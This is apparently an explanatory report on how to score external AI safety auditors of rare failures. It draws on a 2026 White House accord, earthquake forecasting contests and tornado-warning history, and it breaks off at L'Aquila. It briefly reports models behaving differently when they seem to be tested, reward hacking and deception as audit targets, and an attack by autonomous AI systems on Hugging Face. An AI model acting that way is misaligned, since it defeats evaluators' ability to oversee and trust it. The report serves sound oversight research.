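# How to score AI safety auditors when the failures they predict almost never happen

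## Why auditors of rare failures are hard to judge

AI safety auditing is the assessment of an AI system's safety by people outside the team that developed it. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but their agreement doesn't explain how to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Serious failures, such as an AI system helping someone carry out a biological attack, are so rare that a careful auditor and a careless one could keep the same clean record for decades, which makes it hard to judge them by whether their predictions come true.

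### The White House accord and its deadlines

The agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Donald Trump released on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

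*Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). An internal team checks that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the control and monitoring systems operate as intended, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

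The dates came after the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

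The auditor's task under the accord is narrow. A company could operate every control as intended and still release a dangerous model because the controls tested for the wrong thing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also objected that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's own firm sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter entry rules, but the gap is real, and the companies acknowledge it. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for auditors who work inside a company (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are as yet no standards for what such people should see or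 how they should report it.

Desai's remedies are minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. These all concern how an auditor works. An accredited auditor with no conflicts can still be wrong by a factor of ten about how likely a failure is, and detecting that error requires a way to score the auditor's predictions.

### Who does the work and what they produce

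Companies and journalists use "auditor", "evaluator" and "assessor" for much the same job. This report uses "auditor" for all three, and "forecaster" for someone whose only output is a probability.

The field is small. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) names four organisations whose staff will assess the company from inside: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems for clients.

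Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one engagement, in which staff of the nonprofit research lab spend six weeks on site from early December. They get a handful of models (at least one internal to OpenAI), transcripts of earlier tests, and the company's safety documentation. They judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which is when a model exploits the measure of success instead of doing the task.

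An auditor may deliver a probability, a finding or an opinion. A nuclear engineer who estimates the yearly chance of a meltdown produces a probability, which one can score once the year is over. A finding is a specific flaw, such as a monitoring program that misses a certain kind of sabotage, and other people can try to reproduce it. But a finding is only as good as the test behind it, and according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An opinion is a judgement on a company's claim about itself. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought it plausible that the models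 had crossed the company's early warning threshold. One can't score a word like "low" until somebody attaches a number to it.

### Keeping score

All scoring starts by checking an assessment against ground truth, meaning whether the failure occurred or whether the flaw was there. The base rate is how often the event happens across comparable cases. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome into a score.

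The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An auditor who gives a failure a probability of 0.2 scores 0.04 if it does not happen and 0.64 if it does.

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The Brier score passes this test. Suppose an auditor believes the chance of failure is q but reports p. The expected score is

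q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The auditor's report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest, at zero, when p = q. Reporting a higher or lower probability adds the square of the difference between p and q to the penalty.

The log score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the auditor gave to what happened, and higher is better. The two rules differ most in how they treat certainty that turns out to be wrong. If an auditor gives a failure zero probability and it happens, the Brier score is 1, its worst possible value, but the log score is minus infinity.

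Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. But calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell dangerous systems from safe ones, because a forecaster who gives the base rate for every system will also be well calibrated.

Findings need other measures. The detection rate is the share of existing flaws that an auditor finds, so an auditor who finds seven of ten has a detection rate of 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound systems that an auditor reports as flawed, so an auditor who reports two of twenty has a false alarm rate of 10%. Neither rate means much without the other, since an auditor who reports every system as flawed will miss nothing. The great advantage of these rates is that we can compute them without waiting for a disaster,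 provided someone knows which flaws were present.

### Two auditors and a hundred clean years

Suppose two auditors assess the same systems over 100 independent system-years, where a system-year is one system operating for one year. Auditor A gives each system-year a failure probability of 0.001, and auditor B gives 0.01. This tenfold difference could determine whether a regulator permits a system or bans it.

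If B is right, the chance that no failure occurs in the whole period is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none occurs, A scores better than B under either rule, despite being wrong.

| Failures in 100 system-years | Brier total, A | Brier total, B | Log total, A | Log total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.0100 | −0.10 | −1.01 |
| One | 0.9981 | 0.9900 | −7.01 | −5.60 |

A single failure reverses the order and makes B look better. This can also be an error, though a less common one than wrongly favoring A, because even if A is right, there is a 9.5% chance of at least one failure.

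If A is right, a century without failure has a probability of about 90%, against 37% if B is right, so a clean record is about 2.5 times as likely on A's view. Someone who initially thought A and B equally likely to be right should end up about 71% confident in A. That is some evidence for A, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two safety regimes. An auditor C who predicted zero every time, without ever looking at the systems, would have scored better than both.

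If n independent trials produce no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

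A hundred clean system-years therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 3%, and both auditors' figures are below that. Ruling out B's figure of 1 in 100 would take about 300 clean system-years, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000. If each of the six companies in the accord ran five independent systems, they would need a century to accumulate 3,000 system-years.

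Even this is generous, because it assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand copies of one model share whatever flaw the model has, so for that flaw they are closer to one trial than to a thousand. AI companies also replace their models often, and a clean record for one model is uncertain evidence about the next.

### Rewarding an auditor and ranking auditors

A proper scoring rule can reward an auditor even when there are too few failures to rank auditors. Auditors maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe, and this holds even if no failure ever occurs.

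Auditors gain little from estimating the rate of a rare failure accurately. If a contract pays $1 million per system-year, minus $1 million times the Brier score, and the true rate is 0.01, an auditor who reports 0.01 can expect to earn only $81 more than one who reports 0.001 ((0.01 − 0.001)² × $1 million). That is too little to justify spending six weeks inside a company to learn which figure is correct. Multiplying the stakes by a thousand raises the difference to $81,000, but the honest auditor then forfeits about $980 million in any year with a failure.

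Ranking auditors requires enough outcomes to distinguish skill from luck, and a board that must choose an auditor by the end of December has hardly any. Making auditors compete on their scores can also destroy the honesty that the scoring rule was meant to protect. Over ten system-years with a true failure rate of 0.01 per system-year, there is about a 90% chance that no failure occurs. An auditor who believes the rate is 0.01 but reports zero will therefore beat an honest rival about nine times in ten. If the auditor with the best record wins the next contract, and the margin of defeat doesn't matter, reporting zero is sensible.

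### Four difficulties

The two auditors illustrate the difficulty of having too few events. Earthquake forecasters and nuclear engineers, who have faced this problem longest, pool many regions or reactors, or count precursors, the lesser events that could have led to the serious one. AI has precursors too. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that OpenAI had identified six new incidents in September 2026, when it proposed a voluntary scheme for reporting them.

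Warnings also change outcomes. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of failure at 0.2, the company repairs the system, and nothing happens. The auditor's Brier score is 0.04. A rival who saw no problem and said 0.001 gets a score 40,000 times smaller and appears to be a far better judge. Something like this may already be happening. Rugaber and colleagues noted that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord, and nobody can observe what that model would have done if released. Auditors could instead estimate the chance of failure if the company releases the system unchanged, but then only the warnings that the company ignores can be scored.

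Auditors can also depend on the company they audit. The most familiar reason is that the company pays them, which an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat changed. An unpaid auditor can still depend on the company in other ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce keeps editorial control and will publish which requests OpenAI declined. Friendship may matter too. Two academics Krywko interviewed for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* feared that auditors with a desk and a badge would come to identify with the staff around them. One of them, the law professor Lilian Edwards, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

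A company's control over information also makes its auditor harder to judge. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which may well be true, was that the material could speed up other AI developers. But without that evidence, outside readers can't retrace the evaluators' reasoning, which is the only check available while no failure has occurred.

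The last difficulty is blind spots that auditors share. Agreement among auditors is good evidence only if they could have erred separately, and often they could not. This matters when ground truth is missing and agreement is used as a substitute, an idea that peer prediction builds on by paying people according to how their reports relate to other people's. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research wrote that outside tests until recently often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By its account, such tests could not have caught the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was arguing for the kind of access it now has, but its reasoning holds regardless, since ten auditors who all tested the final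 version would have agreed with one another and all missed the problem.

Auditors with inside access may still have blind spots, though different ones. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. The models themselves are another source of error that auditors share. Krywko reported that in August 2026 Transluce found that leading models behave somewhat differently depending on the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company staff more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. If a model behaves better for anyone who seems to be testing it, a second auditor using the same methods will mostly repeat the first one's mistake.

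## Earthquake forecasting contests: proper scores when events are few

Seismologists have run public contests between forecasts of rare events since 2006. Strong earthquakes seldom strike any one place, so the organisers pool thousands of places and compare every forecast with what happens next. The main organiser is the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international project that began in California in 2007. Its experience shows how much a proper scoring rule can reveal about forecasters when most of the events they forecast never happen. One of the scores that seismologists used could rank a wrong forecast above a perfect one, a mistake that designers of auditor rankings could easily repeat.

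### How CSEP runs a contest

CSEP grew out of a contest between five-year forecasts for California, which modellers had to submit before 1 January 2006. By the time *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) reviewed its first decade, CSEP was testing more than 400 models and model versions at centres in California, Europe, New Zealand and Japan.

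The organisers divide a region into bins by place, period and magnitude. One bin might cover a square 0.1 degrees on each side, over five years, for magnitudes from 4.95 to 5.05. Every model gives an expected number of earthquakes for each bin. If that number is λ, the probability of at least one earthquake is 1 − e^(−λ), under the usual assumption that the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

Most of these probabilities are tiny. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) uses 0.001 as its standard case because it is comparable to the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck there. Auditor A gave the same probability for a failure in the earlier example.

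CSEP scores forecasts only against earthquakes that happen after submission. A modeller who tests a model on past earthquakes may have built it around them, even without meaning to. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a compromise, pseudo-prospective testing, in which modellers build their models on only the earlier part of the historical data and test them on the later part. But Schorlemmer and colleagues warn that the modeller may still know what the later part contains. CSEP therefore fixes the region, the bins, the source of the earthquake data and the scores in advance. Modellers whose forecasts change over time hand over their code, and the testing centre runs it without them.

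AI auditors could easily adopt most of this. They could register a probability for every system before its release, with an agreed definition of failure and an agreed end date. But they couldn't easily get as much data. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* compares over 50,000 next-day forecasts, produced by 27 models between August 2007 and August 2018, with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more, or about 54 a year.

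Schorlemmer and colleagues call lack of data the main limitation in testing earthquake forecasts, and they leave open how long a contest must run before its result is meaningful. They also report that tests of a hazard model for a single site have very little power to detect errors, so only a model for a whole region is worth testing. A test of an auditor who assesses only one company has the same weakness as a test of a single-site model.

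### The parimutuel gambling score

Some earthquake forecasters issue alarms instead of probabilities, and some cover only part of a region. To compare them all, seismologists devised the parimutuel gambling score, in which forecasters bet against one another in every bin. Let p̄ be the average forecast for a bin. A forecaster who said pᵢ receives pᵢ/p̄ − 1 if an earthquake happens and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p̄) − 1 if it doesn't. The rewards in each bin add up to zero.

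Serafini and colleagues proved that this score is improper when three or more forecasters compete. Suppose the true probability is q. Multiplying the first reward by q and the second by 1 − q, and adding them, gives the expected reward:

(pᵢ − p̄)(q − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

If the true probability is below the average forecast, everyone below the average can expect to gain, and those furthest below gain most. To see how this treats a perfect forecaster, subtract the expected reward of someone who says exactly q. The difference is

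(pᵢ − q)(q − p̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

which is positive whenever pᵢ and p̄ lie on opposite sides of q. A forecaster can therefore beat the truth by erring in the opposite direction from the crowd. Suppose the true probability is 0.001 and three forecasters say 0, 0.001 and 0.003. The average is about 0.0013, and the forecaster who said zero can expect four times the reward of the one who was exactly right.

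With only two forecasters, the average is the midpoint between their forecasts, and the forecaster closer to the truth has the higher expected reward. But seismologists had also scored models one at a time against a shared reference model and then ranked the results, which reintroduces the bias. If the true probability is 0.001 and the reference model forecasts 0.004, a model that forecasts zero has an expected reward of about 0.0010, while a model that forecasts the true probability has an expected reward of about 0.0009.

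Grading auditors against the average of their peers creates the same problem. Adding a third auditor could reverse the order of the first two even if neither changed a forecast, so an interested party could enter a forecast just to shift the ranking. The Brier and log scores avoid this because they use only the auditor's own forecast and the outcome. *The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025) reports that pyCSEP, the software seismologists now use for these tests, offers both.

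### Brier and log scores at low probabilities

Both scores are proper, but they penalize errors differently. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

Under the Brier score, forecasting p when the true probability is q adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty. A forecast of zero adds q², and any forecast above 2q adds more. If the true rate is 0.001, a forecaster who says zero will therefore beat one who says 0.0021 on average, even though the first dismisses the risk altogether and the second only roughly doubles it. This happens because the Brier score depends only on the absolute size of the error.

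Under the log score, the expected cost is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

When both probabilities are small, this is close to q(r − 1 − ln r), where r is the ratio p/q. The penalty depends on how many times too high or too low the forecast is, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

| Forecast when the true rate is 0.001 | Expected cost, Brier | Expected cost, log |
|---|---|---|
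| 0 | 0.0000010 | Unlimited |
| 0.00001 | 0.0000010 | 0.0036 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.0000010 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000810 | 0.0067 |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of zero from one of 0.0001. The log score does, but it doesn't always penalise understating a risk more than overstating it. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that when two forecasts err by the same absolute amount, the log score gives the larger penalty to the one that is too confident in the likelier outcome (here, no failure), whereas the Brier score penalises both equally. When two forecasts err by the same ratio, however, the log score penalises overstating the risk more. The penalty for overstating it tenfold is almost five times the penalty for understating it tenfold, and an auditor would have to understate it more than 2,000-fold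 to be penalised as much. A regulator who fears understated risks more than false alarms might want a different proper rule, and Waghmare and Ziegel describe many proposals for rules that put extra weight on chosen outcomes.

The case for the Brier score is mostly practical. Its worst value is 1, so a contract can use it to set a fee, and no single failure can wipe out years of good forecasts. But at failure rates of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, tenfold errors in a forecast barely change the score, and those are the errors an oversight board cares about most.

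Serafini and colleagues suggest that the log score may be the right choice when officials issue alarms above a set probability, because overconfidence there can lead to deaths. But under the log score, one failure can decide a contest. An auditor who carelessly typed zero for one system out of a thousand would receive an infinite penalty if that system failed, and would finish last however good the other 999 forecasts were. Nobody could collect that penalty, but a contract could bar forecasts below, say, one in a million, which caps the loss from any failure at about 13.8. For auditors of dangerous systems, a log score with such a floor looks better than the Brier score.

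### Declining to name a winner

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) stress in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* that propriety holds only on average, so a proper score can favour the worse forecast when the sample is small. Serafini and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores and express no preference if it includes zero.

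In the simplest version, every bin has the same true probability, so the score difference depends only on how many bins had an earthquake. Serafini and colleagues use that count to calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, a range of plausible values for the true probability. They chose this method because more common ones assume a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the probability is close to zero. They then calculate the expected score difference at each end of the range and prefer a forecast if it is ahead at both.

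The main example has 10,000 bins and two forecasts of the probability of an earthquake in each bin, 0.001 and a third of that. The higher forecast implies about ten earthquakes and the lower about three. Under the Brier score, the method picks the higher forecast only after 13 or more earthquakes and the lower one only after zero or one. If the higher forecast is exactly right, the method picks it 21% of the time, picks the lower one 0.05% of the time, and is inconclusive the remaining 79%. Under the log score, 12 earthquakes are enough to pick the higher forecast, which raises the chance of picking it to 30%.

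The gambling score did far worse in the same test. When Serafini and colleagues scored both forecasts against a reference model that was five times too high, it almost never chose the higher forecast, which was exactly right, and chose the lower one a third of the time.

They also varied the number of bins from 2,000 to 20,000 and found that a preference becomes more likely with more bins. Applying their method to the same pair of forecasts gives these chances of picking the right one.

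| Bins | Higher forecast right, Brier | Higher forecast right, log | Lower forecast right, Brier | Lower forecast right, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 13% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 20,000 | 36% | 53% | 50% | 35% |

The zeros arise because, with 5,000 bins or fewer, even a record with no earthquakes does not provide enough evidence to pick the lower forecast. At 20,000 bins the method still often picks neither forecast. In return, its chance of picking the wrong forecast is below 0.1% in every row.

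An oversight board would also benefit from being able to declare "no preference" between auditors. If it must always name a best auditor, it will usually be rewarding luck. After declaring no preference, the board would keep both auditors, or judge them in some other way, until it has more data. Serafini and colleagues also recommend checking before a contest starts whether the expected amount of data could be enough to tell the forecasts apart.

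### How long the two auditors would need

The log score makes this check easy for auditors A and B, who gave each system-year a failure probability of 0.001 and 0.01 respectively. The difference between their total log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the record is under one auditor's forecasts than under the other's.

Each clean system-year moves this total towards A by ln(0.999/0.99), or about 0.00905. Each failure moves it towards B by ln 10, or about 2.30. One failure therefore cancels about 254 clean system-years.

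If B is right, the total moves towards B by an average of

0.01 × 2.3026 − 0.99 × 0.00905 ≈ 0.0141

per system-year. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total of ln 20, or about 3.00, and 3.00 divided by 0.0141 is about 213 system-years. If nothing ever fails, the total moves steadily towards A, and evidence of 20 to 1 for A takes 3.00/0.00905, or about 331 system-years. Six companies with five independent systems each would need about seven years for the first and eleven for the second.

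These figures are optimistic, because 213 is an average over very uneven histories. If B is right, there is a 12% chance that nothing fails in 213 system-years, and the record would favour A by about seven to one. Two failures in that time would favour B by only 15 to 1. Three or more would favour B by over 20 to 1, but the chance of that is about 36%.

The calculation also assumes that one of the two auditors is exactly right. The interval method of Serafini and colleagues avoids this assumption by comparing the forecasts' scores across the whole range of plausible failure rates. With this method, a record with no failures would have to last about 670 system-years to favour A under the Brier score and about 940 under the log score. The six companies would need between 22 and 31 years to accumulate such a record.

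Correlation lengthens the wait further. Earthquakes cluster because one triggers others, so bins near each other in space and time don't provide independent evidence. Serafini and colleagues concede that treating them as independent is wrong, and suggest a test that allows for correlation between score differences. The pyCSEP software can also partly address the problem by testing the total number of earthquakes against a distribution that allows for more clustering than the Poisson does.

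AI failures may be more strongly correlated than earthquakes, because many products run on the same model. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) considered the extreme case in which every event is a copy of the first. They proved that no contest can then reliably find the best forecaster, however many copies it includes, because the copies add no information.

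For cases in between, statisticians often divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of systems in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If each company's five systems had a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, the divisor would be 3, so the 30 systems would count as only ten independent ones and the seven years would become 21. Nobody can measure the real correlation until enough failures have occurred to show how they cluster.

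### What a prize for first place does

A proper score encourages forecasters to forecast honestly only if they want to maximize their expected score, but a prize for first place encourages them to maximize their chance of winning instead.

Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both are honest, the one who said 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By the same estimate, saying 0.95 instead would raise the chance of winning to 80%. They also cite the winner of a 2017 college basketball contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. He explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

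When failures are rare, the dishonest forecast most likely to win is a zero probability of failure, as the earlier example of ten system-years showed. Switching from the Brier score to the log score doesn't help. In a year without failures, a forecast of zero gets the best possible score under either rule, and a forecaster who cares only about finishing first doesn't mind how badly they lose in other years.

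Competition among several such auditors wouldn't necessarily correct this. Suppose four auditors all give a probability of zero, and the organisers break the tie at random. Each has a 25% chance of winning. An auditor who instead gave a small positive probability would win only if something failed, so doing this would improve their chance of winning only if the probability of a failure during the contest was above 25%.

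*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) uses simulations to estimate how much forecasters can gain by answering dishonestly. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew the true probability distributions competed against 30 others on five numerical questions. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 17.3% of the time after distorting two of the five. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful group randomly chose 0% or 100% for the question they were least sure about. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly did worst of the four groups, behind even the unskilled ones. The advantage of lying shrinks as the number of questions grows, but auditors of rare failures have very few informative questions.

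A small flaw in a score can also push forecasts upwards. Sempere and Lawsen found one at Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website that averages each person's Brier score over the days a question is open. Suppose a question will stay open for a year unless the event happens, and there is a 10% chance that it happens after two weeks and no chance after that. If the event happens, the question closes and the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. The forecast with the best expected score for those two weeks is therefore 74%, although the honest forecast is 10%. The question "will this system fail within a year?" also closes early if the answer is yes. Weighting each score by the share of the planned period that has passed when the question closes fixes the flaw.

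Forecasters can also improve their averages by avoiding hard questions. Sempere and Lawsen proved that someone with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. An auditor with an average of 0.0099, the expected score of a perfect forecaster whose systems all have a 1% failure rate, should therefore refuse any system with a failure probability between 1% and 99%, even though those systems most need an auditor. Similarly, a model that covered only quiet places would have an excellent average Brier score, which counts against Serafini and colleagues' argument that the average can compare models that cover different bins. It is safer to make every auditor assess the same systems, as Sempere and Lawsen recommend for forecasting questions.

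### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best policy. Such a rule has only a limited number of possible results, whereas a forecaster can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so some lies must do as well as the truth. Their solution is to give better forecasters a better chance in a lottery. With n forecasters, the chance that forecaster i wins is

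1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − average R of the others),

where R is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls according to how they compare with their rivals. Forecasters can't change their rivals' scores, so the only way to improve their chances is to maximise their own expected score, and for that they must be honest.

When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

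This is hopeless for rare failures, because the lottery keeps auditors honest by making the result almost entirely a matter of chance. If auditor B is right about the 1% failure rate, B's expected Brier score is better than A's by only 0.000081, and B has a 50.004% chance of winning each lottery. B would need about 400 million independent system-years to have a 95% chance of winning the most lotteries. The log score would separate the auditors better, but Witkowski and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, no honest contest can rank forecasters by an unbounded score. Limiting forecasts to between 1 in 10,000 and 9,999 in 10,000 would bound the log score, but B would still need over a million system-years.

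Paying every auditor according to a proper score avoids the contest, though the payments for accuracy are then tiny unless the stakes are enormous. Auditors may also still want to come first. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a reputation as the best forecaster can be worth more than any prize, and that forecasters can choose which of their results to publicise. They suggest keeping the winners anonymous, which might work on a forecasting website, but auditors need a public reputation to win clients.

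Contests also discourage people from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that six of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting website, commented on 12% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that it was better not to share. An auditor who finds a new way for AI systems to evade monitoring ought to tell every other auditor at once, but when auditors are competing for the next contract, that would help their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen propose scoring a group of forecasters on their joint forecast, so that each gains from informing the others. However, a company or regulator can't tell from a group score which members to hire.

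## Tornado warnings and the L'Aquila trial: judging forecasters after a disaster

Earthquake forecasting contests score every forecast, including the thousands for places where no earthquake happened. Outside such contests, people tend to judge forecasters after a disaster, by that disaster alone. The opposite mistake is to give forecasters full credit for every day when nobody expected a disaster and none happened. A dispute over tornado forecasts exposed this mistake in 1884.

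### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives the combined results.

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
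| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported that 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%, were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Yet Finley's forecasts were far more useful. His detection rate, which meteorologists call the hit rate, was 55% (28 of 51 tornadoes), while always forecasting no tornado would have detected none. A tornado followed 28% of his warnings but only 0.9% of his other forecasts.

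His false alarm rate was 72/2,752, or 2.6%, but his false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false, was 72%. The two are easy to confuse, and they diverge when events are rare because there are so many quiet days that could draw a false warning. If one AI system in a hundred is dangerous, an auditor who detects 90% of dangerous systems and wrongly reports 5% of sound ones will be wrong in about 85% of their warnings.

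Several critics proposed better measures. Gilbert left out the 2,680 easy successes and divided the hits by the sum of hits, false alarms and misses. He then refined this measure by subtracting the hits expected by chance. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate from the detection rate. Under each measure, issuing a warning improves a forecaster's expected score only if the probability of a tornado is above some threshold. The last column gives that threshold for one more warning added to Finley's record.

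| Measure | Finley | Always "no tornado" | A warning pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 0.966 | 0.982 | 50% |
| Gilbert's first measure | 0.228 | 0 | 19% |
| Gilbert's second measure | 0.216 | 0 | 19% |
| Peirce's measure | 0.523 | 0 | 1.8% |

Suppose the chance of a tornado is p. One more warning adds an expected p/51 to the detection rate and (1 − p)/2,752 to the false alarm rate. The warning is expected to raise Peirce's measure if the first amount is larger, which is true when p is above the base rate of 51/2,803. A forecaster scored by Peirce's measure would therefore warn at a probability about 27 times lower than one scored by the share correct.

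The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that gives Finley 0.142. Murphy points out that it equals the square of the correlation between forecasts and events. It is also the proportion by which the Brier score improves if, rather than always giving the base rate, a forecaster gives a 28% chance of a tornado when Finley forecast one and 0.9% when he didn't. By that standard, Finley's forecasts were informative, but most of the uncertainty remained.

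None of these measures bases the threshold on the harm at stake. Murphy quotes an 1890 paper in which Nichols argued that a probability too low for an ordinary weather forecast might justify a tornado warning. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the event is above C/L.

A change in a forecaster's warning threshold can also look like a change in skill. Brooks, whose analysis Glahn (2005) discusses, found that US forecasters correctly warned of more tornadoes in the late 1990s than earlier in the decade, but concluded that they had probably become readier to warn rather than more skilled. An oversight board could likewise think an auditor has become more skilled when the auditor has only started reporting more systems as dangerous. If the board asks for probabilities, it can avoid this mistake by setting the threshold itself.

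### The L'Aquila trial

Small earthquakes began near the Italian city of L'Aquila in December 2008 and became more frequent, with over a hundred in March 2009. Public alarm grew after Giampaolo Giuliani predicted a strong earthquake from measurements of radon gas (Crispi 2018, *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*). On 31 March the national Civil Protection Department convened experts from its Major Risks Commission in the city. Shortly before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the tremors were normal and posed no danger. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

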